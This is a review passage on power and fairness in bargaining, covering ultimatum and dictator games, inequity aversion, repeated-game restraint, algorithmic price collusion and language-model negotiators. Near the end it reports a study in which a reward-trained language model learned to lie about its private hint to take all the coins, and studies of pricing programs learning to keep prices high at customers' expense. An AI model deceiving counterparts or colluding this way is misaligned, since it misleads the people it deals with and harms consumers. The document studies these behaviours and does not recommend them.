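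Researchers may publish mainly the experiments that work, which would make the average of published studies too high and could explain why it looks stronger than the results of the large replications. The averages also obscure the difference between having power and feeling powerful. Wei and Jiao (2024), in *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, combined results from 154 studies and separated the two. They found that having power made people feel powerful, which reduced their inhibition, but that it also directly increased inhibition. Felt power explained behaviour better than actual power.

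In exchange networks, any disinhibiting effect of power should therefore be weak when experimenters hide the network from participants and stronger when they explain it. Explaining it would also show participants how unequal their earnings are, so it could strengthen both disinhibition and fairness concerns. None of these studies measured how an advantaged person divides gains with partners who compete for a deal. They give more support to the view that power amplifies existing motives than to the view that it removes concern for fairness.

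### When a fairness norm lowers power use

An equity norm seems most likely to restrain A when A can compare the two parties' shares and contributions and cannot claim to have earned the larger share. Outside the laboratory, people often lack the information to make this comparison. Alwin describes research by David Gartrell in which people often did not know what others earned, and relied on a few personal contacts for what they did know. A factory owner who knows the price of a part but not what it costs the workshop to make cannot tell how unequal the gains are.

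What A does also depends on whether anyone else can see it. Hoffman and colleagues ran a version of the dictator game in which nobody, including the experimenters, could find out how much each person gave. Givers each took an envelope of ten $1 bills and ten slips of blank paper to a private place, kept ten items and sealed the other ten inside. Some envelopes instead held only paper, so a receiver who got no money could not be sure that the giver had kept it. About two-thirds of the 36 people gave nothing, and only two gave exactly half.

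Hoffman and colleagues concluded that people share mainly because they care what others think of them, and much less because they want equal outcomes. The blank envelopes may also have given people an excuse to share less, since a receiver could blame bad luck. Still, participants in most network experiments know that the experimenters can see their choices. Some of the restraint that looks like a private sense of fairness may therefore come from a wish to look decent to them.

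Two people can easily compare their rewards when they divide one pool of points, but less easily when one gets parts and the other gets money. Comparison does not necessarily favour the weaker side. Experiments that Alwin reviews found that people accept unequal rewards more readily when they have clear expectations based on what each person contributed. A 16–8 division will satisfy an equity norm if the factory and the workshop can both see that the factory did two-thirds of the work on a joint product. If both can see that they did equal work, the division will violate that norm and the factory will find it harder to justify.

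Random assignment to positions and a common pool of points meet two of these conditions, yet people in A's position still got about 23 points in the three-person line. The gradual rise in A's share may be part of the reason. If A bases a just share on what A got in the previous round, 13 points after 12 gives a felt justice of only +0.08, and 23 after 22 gives +0.04. A could move from an equal split to 23–1 without ever feeling much overpaid. B would notice more, since a fall from 2 points to 1 gives −0.69. Cook and Emerson's participants, by contrast, saw the whole gap at once, and it was too large to seem like a small change from the previous round.

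## Inequity aversion and rejected offers in bargaining games

Someone who would happily take 23 of 24 points may still have to offer the other person more than one, because people sometimes prefer nothing to an unfair share. Economists study such refusals with the ultimatum game, in which both players get nothing if the responder refuses the proposer's division. Hoffman and colleagues also used this game.

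### Offers and refusals

If both players care only about money and play once, the responder should accept a single point out of 24, since refusing earns nothing. The proposer should foresee this and keep 23.

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiment of this kind in 1982, with German participants. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, count 79 offers in that study, of which 61 per cent gave the responder between 40 and 50 per cent of the money and 8 per cent gave less than a fifth. Later experiments had similar results. Among the 875 offers they pooled from six research teams, 71 per cent were between 40 and 50 per cent of the money, fewer than 4 per cent were below a fifth, and almost none were above half.

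Responders often refuse low offers, and they refuse less often as offers rise. In a 2004 meta-analysis of 75 ultimatum games, Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen found that proposers offered 40 per cent of the sum on average and that responders refused 16 per cent of offers. This refusal rate understates how willing people are to refuse low offers, because most proposers avoid making them.

Alvin Roth and colleagues ran the game in Israel, Japan, the United States and Yugoslavia in 1991. Offers were highest in the United States and Yugoslavia, where responders also refused more often than in Israel or Japan. Proposers seem to have had a fair idea of what local responders would accept. Joseph Henrich and colleagues later ran the game in small-scale societies, including foragers and herders, and found higher offers where people bought and sold more in markets. Average offers varied widely,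 but in no society were they close to what self-interest predicts.

### Generosity without the threat of refusal

A proposer who offers 10 of 24 points may be generous or may only fear a refusal. The dictator game removes this fear because the responder has to accept. In 1994, Robert Forsythe and colleagues found significantly lower offers in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game. About 20 per cent of dictators gave nothing, about 20 per cent gave half, and the rest gave something in between.

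*Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) summarises a 2011 meta-analysis by Christoph Engel, in which dictators gave 28.3 per cent on average and 36 per cent of them gave nothing. Out of 24 points, the average gift would be 6.8, compared with an average ultimatum offer of 9.6, so fear of refusal would account for about 3 of the 9.6 points. This estimate is rough because the two averages come from different experiments. Some of the 6.8 points may also reflect a wish to look decent, since dictators gave much less when Hoffman and colleagues made the dictators' choices untraceable.

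The gap between offers in ultimatum and dictator games may depend on where people live. Cochard, Le Gallo and colleagues (2021), in *Social preferences across different populations*, combined 96 results from ultimatum games with 144 from dictator games to test whether offers differ. An earlier version of the paper reports that the less economically developed a country is, the harder it is to find a difference. This held for three measures of development, including the share of people with a bank account. Proposers in poorer countries may fear refusal less, or dictators there may give more, as Engel's results suggest.

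If people in A's position in the three-person line were as generous as the average dictator, they would leave their partners nearly 7 points, but they leave about 1. Experimenters assign positions at random, so there is no obvious reason why people in A's position should be less generous than others.

### A formula for disliking inequality

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt offered an explanation in which people's preferences stay the same and only the situation changes. They assumed that some people care only about their own money, while others have inequity aversion, a dislike of having less than other people or more. For two people, satisfaction is

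U = own points − α × (points by which the other is ahead) − β × (points by which one is ahead).

Only one of the two penalties can apply to an actor at a time. Suppose A gets 16 points and B gets 8. If B's α is 1, B's satisfaction is 8 − 8 = 0, the same as if both got nothing. If A's β is 0.25, A's satisfaction is 16 − 2 = 14.

Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is never larger than α, because earlier research had found that people mind being behind more than being ahead. They also assumed that β is at least 0 and less than 1. Someone with a β of 1 would be willing to throw away a point to reduce their lead, which seems implausible. Some people do enjoy being ahead, but Fehr and Schmidt showed that such people hardly affect the predictions for these games.

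The formula gives the lowest offer a responder will accept. If A offers B s points out of 24, with s below 12, A will be ahead by 24 − 2s. Accepting gives B a satisfaction of s − α(24 − 2s), and refusing gives 0. B therefore accepts if

s ≥ 24 × α / (1 + 2α).

The threshold is α/(1 + 2α) of the total. If α is 1, that is one-third, or 8 of 24 points. The threshold stays below one-half however large α is, so B never refuses an equal split.

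If A had no fear of refusal, A's choice would depend on β. Giving B one more point lowers A's payoff by one and raises B's by one, so the gap narrows by two. The narrower gap adds 2β to A's satisfaction, so A shares willingly only if β is more than 1/2. If β is lower, A shares only as much as B requires.

Fehr and Schmidt chose a distribution of α values that roughly fits the rejections in ultimatum games. The table applies this distribution to 24 points and also gives the average points each offer would earn a proposer who cared only about points.

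| Responder's α | Share of responders | Lowest offer they accept | Chance that a responder accepts this offer | Selfish proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | Anything above 0 | 30% | about 7 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 6 | 60% | 10.8 |
| 1 | 30% | 8 | 90% | 14.4 |
| 4 | 10% | 10.7 | 100% | 13.3 |

The selfish proposer does best by offering 8 points. An experimenter who saw only the offer might think the proposer fairly generous.

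Fehr and Schmidt chose these values to fit the ultimatum game, so that fit is not evidence for the formula. The evidence has to come from other games, and the formula fits the dictator game poorly. Under the formula, a dictator gives half if β is above 1/2 and nothing if it is below 1/2, yet about 60 per cent of the dictators in Forsythe's experiment gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt reply that the discomfort of being ahead may grow faster as the lead grows. A dictator might then give away 6 points to avoid the greatest discomfort and keep the rest.

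Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels proposed a similar model at about the same time, in which people compare their payoff with the group's average instead of with each other person's payoff. The two models are hard to tell apart when only two people play. In the three-person line, the average is always 8 points, so A would be 4 points above it even after an equal split with B.

### When someone else can take the deal

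With three people, Fehr and Schmidt average the penalties over the other two, so each gap counts half as much. Suppose A offers B one point, and C will accept the offer if B refuses. Let B's α be 1 and β be 0.6.

If B refuses, A gets 23 points, C gets 1 and B gets 0. B is 23 behind A and 1 behind C, so B's satisfaction is −½ × 24 = −12. If B accepts, B has 1 point, is 22 behind A and is 1 ahead of C, so B's satisfaction is 1 − 11 − 0.3 = −10.3. B dislikes both outcomes but accepts because refusing would be worse.

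If A and B were alone, B would refuse, because accepting would give B a satisfaction of 1 − 22 = −21 and refusing would give 0. B has the same preferences when C is present, but refusing no longer prevents the inequality, because C gets the deal instead.

More generally, accepting any offer of s points, up to 12, leaves B better off than refusing by

s × (1 + α − β/2).

This is always positive because β is less than 1, so B accepts any positive offer. B also wants the deal more as α rises. With the values above, each point is worth 1.7 to B, compared with 1 to someone who cares only about points. The extra value comes from being less far behind A and no longer behind C.

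The same reasoning applies when B and C make the offers, as they do in most experiments on the three-person line. Fehr and Schmidt proved that when at least two people bid for one partner, who can only accept or refuse the highest bid, the partner gets everything, whatever anyone's α and β are.

A also has less reason to share. If A gives B one point, A's lead over B shrinks by two and A's lead over C shrinks by one. Each reduction is weighted by half, so A gains 1.5β by giving up the point and shares willingly only if β is more than 2/3. With more partners the threshold rises further, to (n − 1)/n for n people in total.

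Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 40 per cent of people have a β of 0.6. Such people would split equally with a single partner but take everything in the three-person line. The value of 0.6 is partly a matter of convenience, because offers of half the money show only that β is above 1/2. Some of the people who make these offers may have a β above 2/3.

Competition does not always remove the threat of refusal. If A makes one offer to both B and C, and B expects C to refuse it, B can leave everyone with nothing by refusing too. With an α of 1 and a β of 0.6, B would then refuse anything below about 7 points. If C has the same preferences, neither has a reason to accept alone, whereas two people who cared only about points would. But one partner with an α of 0 is enough to end the joint refusal. Under the assumed spread of values, the chance of at least one such partner is 51 per cent with two partners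 and 83 per cent with five.

The threat would also return if the chosen partner could still cancel. Suppose B wins by bidding 23 but can then withdraw, leaving all three with nothing. With the values above, B would withdraw. A would do better to accept a bid of 16 from C, who would keep 8 points and not withdraw. Fehr and Schmidt suggested this game as a test of their theory. Brown and colleagues studied markets with a similar feature, where sellers who felt badly paid could deliver poor quality, and buyers paid well although sellers outnumbered them.

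### Experiments with competing partners

Roth and colleagues' 1991 study included a game with nine proposers and one responder. The proposers made offers at the same time, and the responder could accept or refuse the highest. Within five or six rounds, the responder was getting practically all the money in all four countries. The differences between countries in the ultimatum game did not affect this outcome, as Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts.

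In a 1997 experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rullière, one proposer offered a share of 50 francs to five responders, and chance decided which of those who accepted would get it. Each responder stated in advance the lowest offer they would accept. By the fifth and last round, 71 per cent of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero, and the average offer had fallen to 15 per cent of the money. Every offer was below 25 per cent, which is rare in the ordinary ultimatum game. Offers were still falling when the experiment ended, although proposers did not learn the responders' minimums. Fehr and Schmidt caution that this was a single study with few independent observations.

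A theory in which everybody is selfish predicts the same results for both games, but it fails in the ultimatum game, where the inequity aversion formula predicts better. The argument for the formula is that it explains behaviour in both games without assuming that competition makes people greedier.

### Bargaining in larger networks

Economists have also run experiments on networks like those that sociologists use. *Bargaining and Network Structure* (Charness, Corominas-Bosch and Frechette 2005; published in a journal in 2007) reports an experiment in Barcelona with seven students in each session. Three of them formed a line in which two sellers could trade only with the same buyer. The other four were two buyers and two sellers. Each pair that traded divided 2,500 pesetas, minus 100 for each round of failed bargaining. Anyone without a deal got 200.

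In theory, the lone buyer in the line should get 2,300, and buyers and sellers in the group of four should split almost equally. After four periods, the experimenters joined the two groups with one new link. In some sessions, the link ran from the lone buyer to a seller in the other group. This should change nothing, because the lone buyer already has two sellers to choose from. In other sessions, the link ran from one of the lone buyer's sellers to a buyer in the other group. All four sellers then compete for three buyers, so every buyer should get 2,300.

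The table shows buyers' average earnings from first-round deals. The ranges cover the two versions of the group of four and, in the last two rows, both of its buyers.

| Buyer | New link | Periods 1–4 | Periods 5–10 | Prediction for periods 5–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone buyer | Should change nothing | 1,443–1,569 | 1,924–1,974 | 2,300 |
| Lone buyer | Should make all sellers compete | 1,403–1,533 | 1,482–1,661 | 2,300 |
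| Other two buyers | Should change nothing | 1,108–1,279 | 1,175–1,248 | 1,200 |
| Other two buyers | Should make all sellers compete | 1,122–1,294 | 1,374–1,537 | 2,300 |

The link that should make all sellers compete raised the earnings of buyers it did not directly involve. Yet buyers in a strong position earned well below 2,300. At best, their earnings were about two-thirds of the way from an equal split of 1,250 to that amount.

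Slow bidding explains much of this. The two sellers in the line raised their offers to the buyer as the session went on. When the new link was the harmless one, the lone buyer's earnings were approaching 2,300 in the final periods. Fehr and Schmidt note that concern for fairness can slow the move toward an unequal outcome without preventing it.

Lone buyers may also have settled too early. In nine cases before the groups were joined, the buyer turned down the first offers and made a counter-offer that a seller accepted. These buyers got 70 per cent of the money on average, compared with 59 per cent for those who accepted in the first round. Some of this difference may reflect ambition, since the more ambitious buyers were probably the ones who turned down offers.

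Participants were also less likely to accept a given offer the more that earlier occupants of their position had received. Everyone changed positions within their original group, and all deals appeared on a board. Charness and colleagues think participants were learning what was normal for each position. If so, the share people consider acceptable changes with experience, whereas the benchmark in Fehr and Schmidt's formula is always an equal split.

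*A Behavioral Study of Bargaining in Social Networks* (Chakraborty, Judd and colleagues, 2010) used much larger networks, with 36 people in each of 54 one-minute games. Every deal was worth $2, and most people could make only a limited number of deals. Participants made 1,271 deals and split one-third of them (423) exactly equally. The average division was about 60–40.

In the networks where everyone could make only one deal, the theory of balanced outcomes predicted at least 30 deals in which one side took nearly everything. Only 10 deals gave one side more than 90 per cent of the money. Participants also refused deals at a cost to themselves. Of the 54 one-minute games, 36 ended while two neighbours could still have made a deal. These missed deals wasted 4.5 per cent of the money available.

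This looks like more restraint than in the three-person line, but the design makes it hard to tell whose restraint it was. Competing partners had only a minute to outbid each other, and participants saw only their own part of the network. Chakraborty and colleagues take the equal splits as a sign that people dislike inequality. In an earlier session without limits on deals, 82 per cent of deals were equal, but purely selfish people might also have split equally there, since nobody could lose a deal to a rival.

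In *The Effect of Network Degree on Bargaining*, D'Exelle, Gutekunst and Riedl (2025) had people from 24 villages in Uganda bargain in pairs and compared the results with how many trading partners each person had in the village. The number of partners affected people's demands as the researchers expected when only one of the two knew how many partners each had, but not when both knew. It affected earnings in both cases.

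### Intentions and norms

Fehr and Schmidt's formula depends only on who ends up with what, so a responder should treat an offer of 2 points out of 10 the same way whatever else the proposer could have offered. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested this in 2003 with ultimatum games in which the proposer had only two options, one of which was always to keep 8 points and offer 2.

| The proposer's other option (proposer–responder) | Responders who refused 8–2 |
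|---|---|
| 5–5 | 44% |
| 2–8 | 27% |
| 8–2 (no real choice) | 18% |
| 10–0 | 9% |

Responders were almost five times as likely to refuse when the proposer had passed up an equal split as when the only alternative was worse for them. They seem to have judged the proposer's intentions as well as the outcome. But 18 per cent refused even when the proposer had no choice, so intentions cannot fully explain the refusals. Sally Blount had similarly found in 1995 that responders accepted lower offers from a random device than from a person who gained by the offer.

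Fehr and Schmidt answer that α and β can stand for a reaction to intentions, since people usually infer bad intentions from unequal offers. But if α changes with the options the proposer turned down, an experimenter cannot measure it in one game and use it to predict behavior in another. Similarly, in the three-person line, B may be less angry with A for accepting 23 points that C freely offered than for demanding them, so B might have a lower α there than in an ultimatum game.

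Chakraborty and colleagues' earlier session suggests that knowing a partner's situation matters. In some games, participants paid a cost for each deal and didn't know their partners' costs. When all the costs happened to be zero, they completed 93 to 97 per cent of possible deals. When everyone knew there were no costs, they completed only 72 to 85 per cent. A high demand may look less greedy if the person could be covering a cost. But participants who don't know their partners' costs also can't tell who is earning more, so the result fits both a dislike of inequality and a reaction to intentions.

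People may also be following a rule about what one should do in a given situation. *Taking games* (Flage, 2025) combined 39 experiments, with 7,262 decisions, in which dictators chose how much money to take from the other person instead of how much to give. These dictators left the other person better off than dictators in the usual game did. The same divisions are available in both games, so a person who cared only about outcomes should choose the same one in each. A rule against taking what belongs to others would explain the difference.

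Fehr and Schmidt proposed testing their formula by having the same people play several games, and Blanco, Engelmann and Normann did this in 2011. Their estimates of each person's α and β predicted average behaviour reasonably well but individual behaviour less well. Drouvelis and colleagues measured both values for their 328 students before the power-to-take game. The values did not account for the differences between versions of the game and explained almost none of the variation between people. So even if the formula is right about why competition weakens restraint on average, it may not identify which people in A's position will hold back.

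### Higher stakes

The formula sets the smallest offer a responder will accept as a fixed share of the total, so someone who refuses less than 8 of 24 points should also refuse less than $800 of $2,400. This seems doubtful, since few people would give up hundreds of dollars over an unfair division. Experimenters have tested it by raising the amount.

Lisa Cameron had Indonesian students play an ultimatum game over 200,000 rupiah, about three months' income. Fehr and Schmidt report that 57 per cent of offers were between 40 and 50 per cent of the money, compared with 66 per cent when the stake was a fifth as large. Larney and colleagues combined 31 studies with 3,233 participants and found that larger stakes had almost no effect on ultimatum offers (0.02 standard deviations). Larger stakes slightly reduced dictators' gifts (0.14 standard deviations), and reduced them more when the gap between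 the stakes was wide. The researchers had expected a weaker effect in the ultimatum game, because a proposer with more money at stake also has more to lose from a refusal.

Even if offers stay the same as stakes rise, refusals may become rarer, since proposers may be guarding against a risk that has shrunk. A 2011 study by Steffen Andersen and colleagues examined refusals directly in north-east India, using a game designed to produce many low offers and stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees ($0.41 to $410). At the highest stake, proposers offered a smaller share, and responders refused hardly any offers. Many offers that people would have refused in a game for a few rupees were therefore safe to make, so a supplier with no competitors may also be unable to rely on the threat of refusal when a contract is worth a great deal.

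## Whether an agent that only maximises its payoff would hold back

A company could hand the factory's buying to a program that pays as little as it can and feels nothing when a workshop goes without an order. The worry that such a program would squeeze its partners harder than people do rests on a short argument:

- People in strong positions hold back because of their emotions and their sense of fairness.
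- An agent that only maximises its payoff has neither.
- Such an agent will therefore use all its structural power.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that taking as much as possible now pays best, which is often false when partners can respond.

### How much restraint depends on feeling

Emotion and fairness explain only part of people's restraint. The table shows how many of 24 points people leave their partner on average, and how many an agent that cared only about its own points would leave.

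| Situation | People leave | A maximiser would leave |
|---|---|---|
| The partner can refuse and has no rival (ultimatum game) | 9.6 | 8 |
| The partner has to accept (dictator game) | 6.8 | 0 |
| Two partners compete for the deal (three-person line) | about 1 | about 1 |

The 8 points are the best selfish offer to the mix of responders that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, so the figure is approximate. The dictator game is the only one of these three cases in which a maximiser would be much harsher than a person. In the three-person line, people take nearly everything despite their feelings and sense of fairness. A maximiser would probably differ more from people in experiments like Cook and Emerson's, where powerful participants held back.

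### Restraints that pay and restraints that do not

An agent that only maximises its payoff will hold back when doing so raises that payoff. If it expects retaliation, it will try to stop short of provoking it. In the power-to-take game, for instance, it would take about two-thirds of the responder's income. If the factory's program cannot check parts before paying, it will leave the workshop enough profit to make honest work worthwhile, which in the earlier example meant a price just above 8. The program will also protect its reputation if other workshops can learn how it treated the last one and would avoid it for treating that workshop badly.

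An agent that only maximises its payoff would not hold back when doing so only lowered that payoff. It would never take less from its next partner out of guilt, as some proposers in the power-to-take game did. It also wouldn't refuse a better offer out of attachment to an old supplier, or give points away because it disliked being ahead. It might still stay with a tested partner when strangers could cheat, but it would leave as soon as a contract removed that risk.

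A maximiser may hold back because of other people's feelings. In the ultimatum game, it offers 8 points only because some people would rather have nothing than accept less. If it played once against another maximiser, it would offer a single point, because the other would accept it. Using maximising programs on both sides of a deal could therefore remove more restraint than using one only on the stronger side.

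Some simulations fit this reasoning. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026) describes an ultimatum game in which the proposer learned from its payoff alone while the responder also had a fairness objective. Splits were much fairer than when payoff was the only objective, and they became consistently equal once the pressure for fairness passed a moderate level. But *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that agents that learned only from payoffs also reached fairer splits when they gave enough weight to past experience and future rewards, which gave responders a reason to hold out for better offers.

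### When refusal restrains A

Suppose the three-person line has no fixed last round, and A values a point in the next round at δ points now, where δ is between 0 and 1. A low δ could reflect impatience or a good chance that the game will end. B and C are each willing to split 12–12 with A, but if A ever takes 23 points, both refuse to deal with A again.

If A holds back, A gets 12 points in every round, which is worth 12 + 12δ + 12δ² + … = 12/(1 − δ). If A takes 23, A gets nothing afterwards. A therefore holds back if

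12 / (1 − δ) ≥ 23, which means δ ≥ 11/23, or about 0.48.

Holding back is worth 30 points to A when δ is 0.6 and 20 points when δ is 0.4. Not holding back is worth 23 points, so A holds back only in the first case, and does so without any concern for B or C.

A shorter refusal can also work, but only if A is more patient. If B and C refuse for two rounds and then return to 12–12, δ has to be at least 0.58. If they refuse for one round, it has to be at least 0.92.

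The same threat can support much less equal terms. If B and C refuse forever only when A takes more than 20 points, A will settle for 20 as long as δ is at least 3/23, or about 0.13. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved that, under fairly mild conditions, sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others can force on them. So prudence can support an equal split, but it gives A no reason to prefer 12–12 to 20–4.

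If only the exploited partner refuses to trade again, A gains by exploiting it however high δ is. A can take 23 points from B and then split 12–12 with C in every later round. A would have earned 12 in those rounds anyway, so it comes out 11 points ahead. With ten partners, A could do this nine times before it had to split equally with the last one.

### Why C would break the refusal

After taking 23 points from B, A can still persuade C to keep dealing. C averaged 6 points per round while A alternated between them at 12–12. A can now offer C 7 points every round and keep 17, so both earn more than before. C has reason to believe the offer because C is A's only partner as long as B stays away. Cheating C would gain A 6 points once but lose it 17 in every later round, so A would benefit only if δ were below 0.26. B can foresee this and has little reason to keep refusing, so the bidding starts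 again.

The threat is therefore credible only if C does better by refusing. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that punishing has to be in the punishers' own interest, and their proof for three or more players relies on rewarding those who punished. B and C could agree, for instance, that whichever of them deals with A during a refusal owes the other a fine of 4 points per round. If C dealt with A, C would then keep only 3 of the 7 points, half of what C could expect once the refusal had worked. But B would need some way to collect the fine.

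Medieval merchants had the same difficulty with rulers who seized their goods or failed to protect them. *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* models this as a city trading with many small merchants. If only cheated merchants stay away, the city always gains by cheating a few of them when trade is at its most valuable level, because it loses almost nothing when those few leave. A general embargo is a stronger threat, but it makes each remaining merchant more valuable to the city, so the city has good reason to treat embargo-breakers well and they have good reason to trust it.

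In 1280, German merchants and most other foreign traders left Bruges because of ill-treatment. The city made a new agreement two years later but soon ignored it when dealing with the Germans, though not with the other foreign traders. The Germans' local organisation could not make its members obey. The German towns then learned to discipline each other. In 1284 they shut Bremen's merchants out of all their trading posts for refusing to join an embargo of Norway. When the Germans left Bruges without the other foreign traders in 1307, the city made an agreement with them and kept it for decades. During another embargo in 1358, Bruges offered Cologne special privileges to break the embargo, but the penalty for disobedience was now permanent exclusion, and Cologne refused.

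Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, argue that guilds did not need to enforce embargoes on their own members, because being able to restrict membership was enough. Either way, the merchants had an organisation, whereas B and C sit at separate computers and have none.

### Power use without a plan

An agent can use power without wanting it or knowing that it has any. Suppose A is a short program that compares the two offers in each round and accepts the higher one. It has no map of the network, no estimate of its own strength, and no instruction to exploit anyone. Its share still rises to 23 points as B and C outbid each other.

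*Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a similar effect among simulated agents that learned to trade goods by trial and error. When a marketplace at the centre of the map always had goods available, the agents' prices converged exactly on the marketplace's price. When the researchers moved it to places that were harder to reach, it still had a strong influence, but the agents also traded with each other at their own prices. Emerson's theory would predict this, since an alternative that is harder to reach reduces dependence less.

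However, learning agents do not always use their positions efficiently. In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), agents negotiated over how to share the gains from forming teams. The results differed from the Shapley value, a standard that rewards each member for what they add to the possible teams. A small neural network could estimate the agents' bargaining positions, so the researchers concluded that they were not too hard to learn. They attributed the difference to the training, in which each agent tried to maximise its own share while its partners kept changing their behaviour.

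### Learning agents that stop undercutting each other

A's advantage depends on B and C continuing to outbid each other. Economists have studied a close parallel in which two pricing programs compete for the same customers. Each gains by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither does than if both do.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated such a market with Q-learning programs. Each program keeps a table estimating how much each possible price will earn in the long run, given the prices both firms charged in the previous round. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, and it updates its table with the result. Random trials become rarer over time.

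The programs could not communicate and had no instruction to cooperate, yet their profits ended up 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. This took about 850,000 rounds on average with typical settings. When the researchers lowered the weight on the next round from 0.95 to 0.35, the figure fell to 16 per cent. When they forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both prices then gradually returned to the old level. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as punishment, which would mean the programs had learned the kind of mutual enforcement that B and C need.

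Later work casts doubt on that interpretation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of the same kind of program, switched learning off, and reproduced both the high prices and the response to a price cut. But in 960 pairs, when the researchers forced one program to raise its price, the other also responded by cutting its own. A single price cut usually lost money, but they calculated that each program's best strategy against its partner would have earned 17.5 per cent more on average. The programs had stopped experimenting before they found it.

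The cooperation also depended on the particular pair. On a scale from 0 for the competitive price to 1 for the monopoly price, programs scored 0.67 with their original partners and 0.13 with unfamiliar ones. When the researchers matched each program with a scripted rival that would keep prices high until undercut, 77 per cent undercut it within four rounds and permanently ended its cooperation. Two learning agents in B's and C's positions might therefore stop outbidding each other, but a newcomer would probably restore the competition, at least until the agents had learned again.

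More capable learners may collude more readily. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that algorithms more advanced than Q-learning reached high prices much faster, and that in some runs each program's strategy was the best response to the other's. But *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that Q-learning programs that experiment enough do not collude, and that there is little evidence that firms use such programs widely. Some evidence from real markets covers pricing software in general. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose where both local competitors had adopted such software, but not where only one had.

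Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained small language models with rewards to set prices, and found that what the models learned depended on the rival they trained against. Models that trained against copies of themselves settled near the competitive price and ignored what the other did. Against a rival that copied their last price, models whose rewards included later profits kept prices at the monopoly level, while models rewarded only for the current round undercut it. A third rival cheated repeatedly unless a costly price war deterred it. The models learned to match its price cuts but never to start the price war, although doing so would have been profitable, because they almost never tried it.

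B and C face this difficulty too. They lose points immediately when they refuse A's offer, and refusing helps only if both do it for long enough, so agents that learn by trial and error may rarely discover that it works.

### Norms learned from human text

An ideal maximiser has no sense of fairness by definition, but this may not be true of the systems that companies use. Large language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, which is full of haggling, complaints about greed and advice to treat others fairly, so they might reproduce norms of fairness along with the language. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) notes that several studies found language models refusing low offers in the ultimatum game, as people do, unless the models were told to act as purely rational maximisers.

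Developers also train these models further with rewards, which may weaken the norms. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues tested this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), using models from several developers. In one game, two players divided coins worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. Each player had only their own hint about who valued the coins more, and the two could exchange messages before making demands. Both did best over time if they told the truth and let the player who valued the coins more take them all.

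Models trained to maximise their own points still told the truth but then demanded all the coins. Each earned 27.5 points per round, compared with almost 50 for models trained to maximise the two players' total. In a simpler game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models at first cooperated more than a selfish player would, but this training gradually removed the extra cooperation.

The results changed when the partner responded to greed. Piche and colleagues trained a model against a fixed partner that cooperated with cooperative players and punished greedy ones, and the model learned to cooperate. A model trained the same way against a larger model that cooperated too readily learned to take more. Each player's hint was a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand valued the coins more, so this model sometimes falsely claimed that its scissors beat the other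 player's rock. Training for reward therefore seems to teach restraint when it raises the model's reward and remove it when it doesn't.

Other kinds of training could have the opposite effect. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that models trained to give answers people like may concede too early in a negotiation. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) makes the general claim that training after text prediction makes models behave less like people, though not necessarily more greedily.

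### Whose payoff, over what period and under what rules

What a payoff-maximising agent does depends on what its designer counts as payoff. If A's reward were the total that all three people earn, A would be indifferent between 12–12 and 23–1, because every deal produces 24 points. Rewarding the total makes agents cooperate when greed wastes something, as in the coin game, but gives them no reason to divide a fixed sum equally. They can also be exploited. Models trained on the total earned 17.5 points per round against greedy models, which earned 50.6.

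A buying program rewarded only for the saving on today's order gains nothing by keeping a workshop in business until next year, even if the program's owner would want that. If a company runs thousands of copies of the program and suppliers tell each other about their deals, a harsh deal made by one copy can damage the others' deals. The company then has a reason to reward restraint that a single copy, considering only its own deals, would not have.

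A longer horizon gives A a reason to hold back only if B and C can make it unprofitable for A to take too much. It does not make an agent considerate in general. In the pricing simulations, programs that gave more weight to later rounds were more restrained towards each other, but their customers paid higher prices as a result.

The rules matter as well. If B could cancel a deal after seeing its terms, A would have to leave B enough to prevent that. If every workshop could see how A had treated the others, A's reputation would be worth more. Designers can also choose how an agent learns. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) states in its title that one class of learning agents cannot keep prices up together. Competition law may do less to restrain such agents, since in many countries it prohibits agreements. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), programs can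 reach and maintain high prices without communicating, and coordination without communication is generally lawful.

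## How AI agents behave when they hold the stronger position

Companies already let language models bargain with weaker partners. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), Walmart uses agents from the software company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Their training and their owners' instructions could each make these agents hold back or push harder, so they are not the pure maximisers assumed in the theoretical argument. Models also change quickly, so results from 2024 and early 2025 are mostly out of date.

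### Ultimatum and trust games

*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) simulated large populations by giving language models the profiles of real people from an international survey of values. When these simulated people played one round of the ultimatum game, proposers offered an average of 41.0 of 100 points, close to the human average of about 40 per cent. Responders refused low offers much more often than high ones.

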